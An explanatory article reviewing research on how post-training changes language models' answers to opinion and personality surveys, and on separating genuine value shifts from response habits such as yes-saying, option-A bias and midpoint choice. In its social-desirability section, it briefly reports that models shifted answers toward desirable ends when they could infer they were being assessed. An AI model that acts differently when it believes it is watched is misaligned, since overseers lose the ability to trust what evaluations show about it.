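# Instilled values or learned response style: what explains the survey answers of post-trained language models

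## What changes in a model's survey answers after post-training, and what could explain it?

Large language models generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Researchers often give them opinion surveys that polling organisations wrote for people, and treat the answers as a measure of the views the models express. A model that has only learned to predict text gives different answers after the further training that makes it a chat assistant. On political questions, its answers usually move to the left.

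One explanation is that post-training gave the model values. Another is that it taught the model a way of answering questionnaires, such as agreeing with any statement, picking option A or choosing the middle of the scale. Both can produce the same survey score, but the difference matters outside the survey. A value would also affect the model's answer when a user asks for advice about immigration policy, while a habit of picking option A would not, because the request has no options to pick from.

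### From base model to assistant

The first stage of training produces a base model from a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. At each position the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and training adjusts the model to make the token that actually followed more probable. Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens to Agents* that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete rather than a command to carry out. Given a survey question, it may well continue with another one.

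Everything after that is post-training, which usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers to example prompts, using the same next-token training as before. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, used roughly 13,000 examples written by human annotators. Newer models often use millions, some of them synthetic.

The next stage, preference optimisation, uses comparisons between a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a constraint on how far it can move from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference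 pairs, without a reward model. SimPO simplifies DPO by removing the comparison with the model's starting point. A post-trained model is called an instruction-tuned model, or "tuned" for short.

Post-training doesn't require survey questions. In a typical example, a user asks the model to explain photosynthesis or correct some code, though some datasets also contain political discussion. Changes in survey answers are therefore mostly a side effect. They could come from the content of the examples, if they tend to favour one side of an issue, or from their style, if they tend to be agreeable or balanced whatever the issue.

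### How a model takes a survey

There is no standard way to ask a model a survey question. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods from three families.

Reading probabilities takes the least compute of the ways to get a model's survey answers. The researcher gives the model a question with lettered options and looks up the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token. This also works on base models, and a single reading gives the answer distribution, meaning the probabilities of all the options. It can go wrong when the model would have started its reply with something like "My answer is", because the letter would then come later than the token being read.

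Alternatively, the researcher can restrict the model's output to the valid options, for instance with a template that has one slot to fill, and record the choice it generates. In a variant, the researcher asks the model to write a percentage for every option.

The third family lets the model write freely, and a person or another model then classifies the text's stance as support, oppose or neutral. This open-ended format is closest to ordinary use, but it relies on the classifier being accurate. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used GPT-4o as the classifier and found 92% agreement when two of them checked a sample of 100 answers by hand.

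The choice of method matters a good deal. Ahnert and colleagues put the same questions with the options in original and reversed order, and with and without letters, then measured how well the answers agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities reached 0.27, a restricted choice 0.74 and classified free text 0.76. (The models were all tuned, and their task was to predict how particular Americans and Germans had answered, so the figures say more about the methods than about any lean of the models themselves.)

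Researchers often have to prompt or sample a base model differently from its tuned version, and some of the measured difference between the two may come from this. Bhatia and colleagues appended "Response:" to each question for their base models, to get an answer at all. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which asks models to estimate how a population would answer, averages several completions from each base model but takes one from each tuned model, whose output is more stable.

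### OpinionQA

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this work. They built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a recurring survey of the US public. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them base models and five tuned on human feedback. "Human feedback" is a broad label here, because two of the five, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, had received supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and no reinforcement learning.

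For each question they read the probabilities of the lettered options, set the refusal option aside, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. They then compared this distribution with the answers of the public, or of one of 60 demographic groups. Their measure, representativeness, is the average over all questions of

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability one has to move, multiplied by how many steps along the scale it has to travel. Suppose all respondents answer "A great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "Not at all". A model with all its probability on "A fair amount", one step away, scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model with everything on "Not at all" scores 0. Options such as "Neither" count as the middle of the scale.

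The base models gave answers closest to those of moderate and lower-income respondents, while OpenAI's larger tuned models were closer to liberal, educated and well-paid ones. The base model davinci had nearly the same similarity score with very conservative respondents (0.772) as with liberals (0.774). The most recent tuned model in the set, text-davinci-003, was further from both groups than davinci, but the drop was smaller for liberals (to 0.721) than for very conservative respondents (to 0.661).

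Much of that distance comes from how concentrated the model's answers are. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option, and no large group of people is that unanimous. When Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the human distributions in the same way, counting only each group's most popular answer, text-davinci-003's answers were close to those of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

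The study is limited as a before-and-after comparison because davinci is not the direct predecessor of either text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different model, code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002. The closest thing to a matched pair is AI21's j1-grande and its tuned version, whose scores differed little. The score with very conservative respondents fell from 0.805 to 0.778, and the score with liberals barely changed (0.786 to 0.788). Even this pair is uncertain, because AI21 may already have tuned j1-grande.

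Santurkar and colleagues also found that the three tuned davinci models gave the "Refused" option only 1.8%, 3.8% and 2.0% of their probability, close to the 1.5% of human respondents who refused and far below the base davinci's 13.7%. These low figures may seem surprising, because developers train assistants to decline to take sides on contentious issues. Some other tuned models gave the option much more, with 16.4% for the small text-ada-001 and 13.1% for AI21's tuned model.

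Shuffling the answer options changed the scores somewhat but left the ranking of the models, and the groups they resembled, largely unchanged. This supports the averages more than it supports single answers, which can flip in both directions and cancel out. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a lean in multiple-choice answers would reappear in dialogue.

### The shifts reported since

Later work on newer models has reported three main changes. First, answers move to the left. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that, on questions from a large US election survey, three model families moved left with tuning and ended up near the average strong Democrat. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports a shift in the same direction. Second, answers become less varied. The tuned models in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample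 from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave the same answer in at least 98% of calls when the prompt asked for a spread, and *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) describes a similar concentration when models pick a number. Third, answers can become more neutral. In one of Bhatia and colleagues' models, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 after fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but by only 0.01 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions.

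All of these changes are measured against a base model, whose political score can be hard to interpret. The score is often close to zero, which can reflect inconsistent answers rather than moderate views. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) warns that base models' answers to political questions are often incoherent or contradictory. If many answers are noise, they pull the average towards zero and make any lean the model has look smaller, an effect known as attenuation. Tuning might then reveal a lean that the base model already had.

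### Value and response style

A value here means a disposition to favour one side of an issue that follows the content of the question across wordings and formats. The term describes a pattern in what a model writes and chooses, whether or not anything like conviction lies behind it. Aldahoul and colleagues likewise use "ideology" as shorthand for regularities in behaviour, with no claim about inner beliefs. The definition here is stricter than some others because the pattern must hold when the wording and format change. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, define a model's value on a topic as the average stance of its free-text answers to questions about it.

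A response style is a habit of answering that does not depend on which position a question states. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) study directional response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content. The classic human example is acquiescence, or yes-saying. Meyer and colleagues stress that answers can be perfectly systematic even when the measured trait has no influence on them.

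In one extreme case, Aldahoul and colleagues dropped the base version of Mistral Nemo from their comparison because it always chose whichever of "Support" and "Oppose" came first. Averaged over the two orders, it would have looked like a perfect centrist. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports another, in which the base version of the OLMo model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions and the tuned version answered "no" to 1,156 of them. A model like this comes out left-wing if most items propose right-wing policies, and right-wing if most propose left-wing ones.

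The two explanations part ways once the question changes while the issue stays the same.

| Change to the question | If a value drives the answer | If a response style drives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the options | Same side, different letter | A habit of picking the first option keeps the letter and changes sides |
| Reverse the wording | "Agree" turns into "disagree", and the side stays the same | Yes-saying gives "agree" both times, and the side changes |
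| Drop the options and let the model write | The text takes the same side | Habits tied to letters or positions have nothing to work on, and the lean fades |
| Offer a neutral option | Clear leans mostly stay where they were | A habit of staying in the middle moves answers to neutral on issue after issue |

It takes more than one of these changes to identify a habit. If the item is "Immigration should be reduced", with the options "agree" and "disagree", a yes-saying model answers "agree" in either order, as would a model that held that view. Only the opposite statement, "Immigration should be increased", separates the two, because the yes-saying model agrees with that as well. But a model that always picks the first option also agrees with both statements if "agree" comes first each time, so reversing the statement without swapping the options would make it look like a yes-saying model.

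Removing the neutral option is the hardest change to interpret, because people's answers change too. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) explains that survey research expects people who would have chosen the middle option to choose weak agreement or disagreement instead. A model could therefore hold a value and still change its answer somewhat. The study also found that all the then-current models it tested changed their answers significantly under alterations that have no such effect on people. If an answer changes with every alteration, it is evidence of instability rather than of a value or a response style.

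### Consistency is necessary but not sufficient

All of these tests look for consistency. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) assume that a model must be consistent to have a value, and they measure consistency across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations. The assumption is reasonable, because a model that supports legal euthanasia under one phrasing of a question and opposes it under another has no position on the issue.

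Consistent answers do not show that a model has a value. Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than tuned ones. The base version of Llama 3 was about 60% more consistent within a topic than the tuned version, but few people would conclude that base models have firmer values. The measure compares answer distributions, so a model that splits its probability evenly between "support" and "oppose" on every question would get a perfect score without favoring either side. OLMo's unbroken run of "no" answers would also pass any paraphrase test that keeps the direction of the question.

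A model that fails a consistency test may still lean toward one view. People fail too, and the larger models were at least as consistent as Moore and colleagues' 165 human participants. A lean toward one view and a habit of picking one option can also affect the same answer. Suppose a model puts 0.9 of its probability on option A when A means "support", and 0.7 on option A when A means "oppose". It picks A both times, so its answer flips when the options are swapped. Yet its average probability for "support" is 0.6, and something in the content must account for the 0.1 above an even split. Whether a lean this weak counts as a value is a matter of degree.

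## How can a value be told apart from a habit of answering?

Psychologists have reversed the wording of questions since at least the 1940s to catch people who agree with everything. Meyer and colleagues put this check into an equation that applies to both people and language models and gives separate figures for a respondent's leaning toward a value and its habit of agreeing.

### The measurement model

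Many questionnaires mix two kinds of item. Agreement with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things" on a scale of neuroticism, indicates more of the trait. Agreement with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less. On a scale of left-wing economic views, "Rich people should pay more tax" would be forward-keyed and "Rich people should pay less tax" reverse-keyed. The equation for a single answer is

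$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

- $x_{ij}$ is the answer that respondent $i$ (a person or a language model) gives to item $j$, as a number on the scale.
- $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.
- $\theta_i$ is the trait, the respondent's position on whatever the questionnaire measures. On a political scale it would be the lean to the left or right.
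- $b_i$ is the directional response bias, positive for a habit of choosing the high end of the scale and negative for the low end.
- $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise, which differs from item to item and averages out over many of them.

The sign $k_j$ applies to the trait but not to the bias, and this makes it possible to separate them. On forward-keyed items the average answer is $m + (\theta - m) + b$, and on reverse-keyed items it is $m - (\theta - m) + b$. These simplify to

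$$\bar{R}_f = \theta + b, \qquad \bar{R}_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes the bias and leaves $2\theta - 2m$. Adding them removes the trait and leaves $2m + 2b$. So half the difference gives the trait, and half the sum gives the bias:

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r), \qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

Here is an invented example of a model scored before and after post-training on a scale from 1 to 5, where a high trait score means left-wing.

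| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Tuned model | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Change | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.9 |

A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report a leftward shift of 1.1 points, more than a quarter of the length of the scale. Only 0.2 of that is a change in the trait, and the other 0.9 comes from the tuned model's greater tendency to agree. Reverse-keyed items are usually scored by subtracting each answer from 6, which turns 2.9 into 3.1 and 3.6 into 2.4, so a researcher who used only those items would report a rightward shift of 0.7 for the same model.

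Most questionnaires reverse-key only some of their items. If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the total score is $\theta + (1 - 2p)b$. The model in the example would appear to move by 0.74 if one item in five were reversed, and by the correct 0.2 if half were. In a balanced questionnaire, a constant habit therefore cancels out of the total, even if nobody calculates the bias.

The split between trait and bias can be wrong if the paired items aren't true opposites. A respondent who wants immigration to stay at its current level would disagree with both "Immigration should be increased" and "Immigration should be reduced". If they answer 2 to each, the trait estimate is a sensible 3.0, but the bias estimate is −1.0, even though both answers reflect the respondent's view. The ends of the scale cause a smaller error. A model with a trait of 4.6 and a bias of 0.9 should average 5.5 on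 forward-keyed items, but the scale stops at 5. The formulas then estimate its trait at 4.35 and its bias at 0.65.

### What sets one model apart from another

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models and treated each model as one respondent. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. They asked each item in a fresh conversation. The questionnaire covers five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and 40 to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They compared the models' answers with archived answers from 20,993 people.

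If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on the forward-keyed items should score low on the reverse-keyed ones, so the two averages correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in their answering habits, the correlation is positive, because someone who agrees with everything scores high on both. In the equation's terms, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait.

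The correlations were negative among people, from −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the trait, and positive among models, from +0.61 to +0.81. The formula $(1 + \rho)/2$ converts a correlation $\rho$ into the share of the differences that is due to bias, which is 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

The correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74 without the five models that gave the same number for every item, so those models alone don't explain the result. Difficulty with the word "not", which is common in reverse-keyed items, doesn't seem to explain it either. When Meyer and colleagues left out the reversed items that contained a negation, no correlation changed by more than 0.08.

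Larger models were only slightly less biased than small ones, and the relation was not statistically significant for any of the five traits. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. The 81–90% figure comes from a panel of mostly open-weight models, many of them small, so it may be too high for the assistants most people use.

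### Why a fixed habit looks like reliability

Researchers who give questionnaires to language models often report that the answers are reliable. They usually mean that respondents who score high on one item of a scale also score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of this, has a maximum of 1.

A fixed habit is enough to produce a high alpha. If one model always answers 2, another 3 and a third 5, and all the items are forward-keyed, each model gets the same score on every item. The items then correlate perfectly and alpha is 1, although no model has responded to the content of any item. If half the items are reversed and scored in the usual way, the model that always answers 5 gets a 5 on the forward-keyed items and a 1 on the others, while the model that always answers 2 gets a 2 and a 4. Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items now rank the models in opposite orders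 and correlate at −1. The positive and negative correlations roughly cancel when averaged over all pairs of items.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real answers. They added 24 measures of willingness to take risks, some questionnaires and some choices between gambles, which another 1,507 people had answered. This brought the total to 29 instruments. On those with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would call good or excellent. On balanced instruments the correlation between items was about zero, and alpha on one of the gambling tasks was −0.52. Across all 29 instruments, the models' apparent reliability fell as the share of reversed items rose (r = −0.95). The relation was much weaker in people (r = −0.41). For the models, it held in all ten prompting set-ups the researchers tried, including some that reversed the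 order of the answer options.

A high alpha is weak evidence that a model has a value, unless about half of the items are reversed. It mostly shows that the models differ from each other in some stable way, which may be a habit of answering.

### A lean that all models share

The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, not the share of the leftward shift that is due to response bias. Suppose post-training raised the trait by 0.6 in every model. The models would still differ from each other as much as before, so the variance of the trait and the bias share would stay the same, however large the shift. The reported political shift is of this kind, because most tuned models move in the same direction.

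A shared lean would show up in the trait estimates. On the personality questionnaire, these estimates clustered near the midpoint, so there is little sign of a strong personality shared by all the models. Political questions could turn out differently, but Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk. They also tested no base models, so their study can't show whether post-training changed the trait, the bias or both. Showing that would require applying the calculation from the worked case to matched base and tuned models, using political items worded in both directions.

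They doubt that post-training is the source of the bias. If training on human approval had taught models to be agreeable, we would expect all of them to lean towards "yes", but some leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. This is a good argument against post-training having the same effect on every model, but it is weaker against the possibility that different developers teach their models different habits.

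The results of a later audit fit that possibility. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a 68-item workplace questionnaire in Lithuanian as 100 real employees, each described by a short profile with details such as age, education and position. To measure yes-saying, they averaged the raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, which is the half-sum from the equation above. The models agreed slightly more than the 263 people in the human sample, by 0.24 of a human standard deviation on average, with a range from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. All six Claude models were below the human average, and all four GPT-5 models were above it, by 0.21 to 0.89. This grouping suggests that the habit has something to do with how a developer builds its models, but it doesn't single out post-training, because models from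 one developer also tend to share training text and design.

In all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked in this audit, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers correlated negatively, as they do in people. This seems to contradict Meyer and colleagues, but the difference lies in who counts as a respondent. Here the respondents were employees played by a single model, who differ in their attitudes but share the model's habits. A bias they all share shifts every answer equally and doesn't affect the correlation, so a model can pass this check and still agree too much.

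### Midpoints and endpoints

The larger differences from people were in how the models used the scale. On average, they chose the endpoints 22 percentage points less often than people did and the midpoint 17 points more often. All 37 models showed both differences, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the full range of the scale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had added that instruction after trial runs in which several models mostly answered 3.

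This need not be a habit. When a model knows only a few facts about an employee, the middle of the scale is often the safest guess. The result also depends on how the researcher records the answer. A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), tested 14 models that return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. Averaged over employees, these probabilities were much closer to the human answers than the single answers obtained by rounding each model's expected score. If a model splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, its expected score is 3, so the single answer is recorded as neutral.

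Reversed items don't correct for a habit of choosing the midpoint, which is a problem when comparing base and tuned models. A respondent who always answers 3 has a forward mean of 3 and a reverse mean of 3, which gives a trait of exactly 3 and a bias of 0. The equation therefore counts the habit as a moderate position. Suppose a model answers 4 on forward-keyed items and 2 on reverse-keyed items whenever it takes a side. Before tuning it picks the midpoint on 60% of items, and afterwards on 20%. Its forward mean rises from 3.4 to 3.8 and its reverse mean falls from 2.6 to 2.2. The formulas give a trait shift of 0.4 and no bias, even though the model's answers when it takes a side haven't changed. A habit of choosing the endpoints, by contrast, makes a mild lean look strong.

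Meyer and colleagues say their equation could be extended to include midpoint and extreme responding, but this would need questionnaires designed for the purpose. A simpler precaution is to report how often the model took a side and, when it did, how often it chose each one. In the example, only the first figure would change, showing that the shift came from how often the model took a side.

### A preference for the word "no"

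When the only options are "yes" and "no", the bias becomes a preference for one of the two words. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for yes-saying in five instruction-tuned models and concluded that, in English, they lean towards "no". His questions were about legal texts, for example whether a contract clause is valid. He asked each question in several ways, including as a neutral choice between two options ("Valid" or "Void"), with the opening "Do you agree that", and with the opening "Do you disagree that". The "agree" version produced 29 to 187% more negative answers than the neutral one. In German and Polish he found no clear pattern.

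Braun also reports that "no" became more frequent in the "disagree" version for four of the five models, and he takes this as a sign that they prefer the word itself, but the comparison doesn't support that. "No, I don't disagree" means that the clause is valid, so a model without any habit would answer "no" as often as it chose "Valid" in the neutral version. Llama 3.1 8B chose "Valid", the first option, 2,915 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version, but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,390 times.

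His published counts allow a fairer test. If a model responds only to the content of the questions, its percentages of "yes" answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions should add up to 100%.

| Model (English questions) | "Yes" to "Do you agree …?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree …?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
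| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure four of the models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o leans in neither direction. Some of the excess may come from models that misread "disagree" as "agree" and so answered both questions alike. A habit of picking the first option may also have inflated the rise in negative answers that Braun found, because his neutral question always listed the affirmative option first. His data show that the wording changed the answers a great deal, but they don't establish a general preference for "no".

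*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for such a preference, although its questions are about tools rather than opinions. A typical question is whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room. A fixed rule gives each question a score from −3 to +3 for how much the tool would help, and the researchers estimate the score at which a model answers "yes" half of the time. A model with a threshold above zero is cautious, meaning that it answers "yes" less often than the rule warrants.

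Sixteen models answered the questions in the original wording, and all of them looked cautious. Dong and colleagues then reversed the wording and asked, for instance, whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model that is really cautious should answer "yes" to most of the reversed questions. Five models (three versions of Gemma, phi-4 and Mistral Small 24B) did, answering "yes" to 19–36% of the original questions and 75–90% of the reversed ones. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B answered "no" to most questions in either wording. The same half-sums and half-differences separate each model's threshold from its word preference. For these four models, the preference for "no" was 3 to 4 points on the score scale, and the real threshold was within one point of zero. The other twelve models stayed cautious after this correction.

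Paraphrasing alone would not have revealed the habit. Dong and colleagues also tried five rewordings that kept the direction of the question, such as asking whether the tool is "appropriate". Under each rewording, at least 15 of the 16 models still looked cautious, including at least three of the four that simply preferred "no".

The same study includes a rare before-and-after comparison. Dong and colleagues altered the internal activations of four models so that they answered "yes" more readily, then trained an unaltered copy of each to imitate the altered one on 940 of the tool questions. All four copies became readier to answer "yes", but their ability to tell helpful tools from harmful ones did not change significantly. Most of this shift changed sign under the reversed wordings, so most of it was a preference for the word "yes". Some of it was more than that, because on two tests without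 yes-or-no answers, the two copies examined more closely had also become readier to use a tool, and more so than copies trained on a simple boost to the word "yes".

This shift shows that one round of training can change a habit and a broader disposition together. On a questionnaire worded in only one direction, the two would appear as a single change. The researchers set out to produce the shift, so it doesn't show what ordinary post-training does.

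### When the habit follows the content

People often answer questionnaires in ways that make a good impression. Survey researchers call this social desirability and usually treat it as a distortion, but the equation counts it as trait. A model trained to give agreeable answers agrees with "I make people feel welcome" and disagrees with "I insult people". If its forward mean is 4.5 and its reverse mean is 1.5, the formulas give a trait of 4.5 and a bias of 0. Meyer and colleagues rule out social desirability as an explanation for the bias they found because it would have appeared as differences in the trait.

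Political questions have socially desirable answers too, at least among the people who write and rate training examples. A model that has learned which views sound acceptable will agree with a statement supporting same-sex marriage and disagree with one opposing it. Reversed items therefore can't distinguish it from a model with a value, and under the definition used here the two may not differ. If the learned answers also appear when the model gives advice or writes an essay, they count as a value under that definition, even if the model learned them because raters liked them.

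Social desirability is a rival explanation only if the answers are limited to situations that look like a test. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė mention some evidence of this for personality. In earlier work, models shifted their answers towards the desirable end of the five traits when they could infer that someone was assessing them. A political lean that appears only when a model can infer this would pass every reversal test in this section and still fail to predict how the model responds to a user who asks for help with a letter about immigration.

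## Do the answers survive a change in the order or labels of the options?

Researchers can detect a habit of agreeing by reversing the wording of a statement. To detect a habit of picking option A, or whichever option comes first, they keep the question the same and change only the order or labels of the options.

### How the check works

Researchers ask the same question several times, using a fresh prompt and a different order of options each time. Three options have 6 possible orders and six have 720, so for long lists researchers use a random sample of orders. A scale from "very important" to "not at all important" would look odd in a random order, so they usually reverse it instead. They then convert each answer from its letter to the option it stood for. If B meant "oppose" in one version and "support" in another, the two Bs count as different answers. Finally, they average over the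 orders and compare the versions.

With two options, let $s_1$ be the probability of "support" when it comes first and $s_2$ its probability when it comes second. Then

$$\text{average} = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 + s_2), \qquad \text{order effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 - s_2)$$

| Behaviour of the model | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Average | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
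| Splits evenly in both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Leans to "support" and somewhat prefers the first option | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Always answers "support" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The first two models have the same average, and both would look moderate on a left-right scale. Only the order effect shows that the first one ignores the content of the question. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded a base model from their comparison for this behaviour.

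### Census questions for 43 models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, applied the check to 43 base and tuned models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, on topics such as a person's sex, whether they have health insurance, and whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. As in OpinionQA, they read the probability of each option's letter. They measured how spread out the answers were with normalised entropy, which is 1 if all options are equally likely and 0 if one option has all the probability.

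The researchers first gave the base models the options in the census's order. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, while most answer "no" to the one about giving birth. The entropy of a base model's answers was about the same on both questions. It depended much more on the model's size than on the question, which made the researchers suspect that the answers had little to do with the questions' content.

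They then put the options in every possible order, with the letters still running A, B, C down the list, and measured how far the average probability of "A" departed from an equal share. For a question with $k$ options, this is

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

All the models had a substantial bias toward the option labeled A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

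Base and tuned models differed once the researchers averaged over the orders of the options. The base models' answers became almost perfectly even, with an entropy of about 1 whatever the question or model size. The tuned models' entropy varied much more from question to question, so the content did affect their answers. Their answers were still closer to an even split than to the US population's answers in the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but even its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Tuning brought answers clearly closer to the census only for the largest models.

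A language model has no sex or health insurance, so an even split may be the most sensible answer to these questions. It doesn't show that the model would also split evenly on immigration. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the work with opinion surveys, including the one behind OpinionQA, and report very similar results. They left out OpenAI's models this time because of the cost.

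### Letter or position?

If the options are always lettered in order from A, a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first option. In a further experiment, mostly on older base models, the researchers shuffled the letters as well, so that a list could begin with "B. Male" followed by "A. Female". Both preferences appeared on most questions, and the preference for the letter was usually stronger, especially in small models.

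They suspected that models prefer "A" because it often begins English sentences. "I" begins them even more often, and when they replaced "B" with "I", the small models switched to preferring "I". With letters that are about equally common in English, such as R, S and N, the preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but the preference for particular positions grew. Researchers who use neutral labels therefore still need to vary the order of the options.

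According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason first. The paper describes reordering the options as the only workable remedy for commercial models that return just text.

### Why even answers seem to represent particular groups

Scores that compare a model with groups of people can mislead when the model's answers split almost evenly. Suppose a model gives 50/50 on every two-option question, while one group of people splits 60/40 and another 90/10. On OpinionQA's representativeness measure, the model scores 0.9 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, so it seems to represent the first group better. But the scores differ only because the first group is more evenly divided. A group that splits 40/60, with the majority on the other side, also gets 0.9.

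Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in every survey they used, the models seemed to represent a group better the more evenly its answers were split across the options. This would explain why the base models in OpinionQA were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. In that survey, these are the income, ideology and religious groups whose answers are closest to an even split. The answers of widowed people and those over 65, whom the models represented poorly, are among the furthest from an even split.

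The ranking of groups in OpinionQA barely changed when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options. This supports their result less than it seems to, because a ranking that came from the groups' own answers, rather than the model's, would also survive shuffling.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after tuning could be another artefact of order and label effects. They have less evidence for this, since they didn't use opinion questions to retest the tuned OpenAI models in which Santurkar and colleagues saw the shift. Three of the largest tuned models they did test (Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models) also departed from the pattern when the options were in their original order. Counting how often a model takes the left-wing side is a more direct measure and avoids the problem, because an even split then scores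 as neutral however divided the public is.

### Changes that bias people and changes that don't

In written surveys, people tend to favour options near the top of the list. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* compares models with this and other known human tendencies, using 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions from the Pew survey behind OpinionQA. Some alterations are known to bias people, such as reversing the options or asking whether something should be "forbidden" instead of "not allowed". Others, such as typos and scrambled letters inside words, don't change people's answers. The nine models include three sizes of Llama 2, each in a base version and a chat version that Meta had trained with RLHF.

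The table shows how far some of these alterations moved the Llama 2 models' answers. The figures are average changes on the study's own scale and don't show direction. The last row gives the effect of one kind of scrambling on the questions also used in the reversal test.

| Alteration | Base 7B | Base 13B | Base 70B | Chat 7B | Chat 13B | Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the options | 24.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
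| "Forbid" versus "not allow" | 60.4 | 55.1 | 42.2 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Add or remove a middle option | 1.1 | 3.5 | 12.2 | 20.1 | 21.3 | 26.5 |
| Scramble letters | 0.3 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 10.8 | 15.0 |

The chat models reacted less than their base versions to most alterations that bias people, though the middle option was an exception. They reacted more to harmless alterations such as typos and scrambling. Typos or scrambling had a significant effect on both versions in 27 cases. The effect was larger for the chat model in 21 of these, and 68% larger on average.

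Reversing the options shifted the 70B chat model's answers by only 0.5 on average. Individual answers may still have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out. But the model did not have a strong habit of picking the first or last option on every question, because that would have shifted all the answers in the same direction and produced a larger average.

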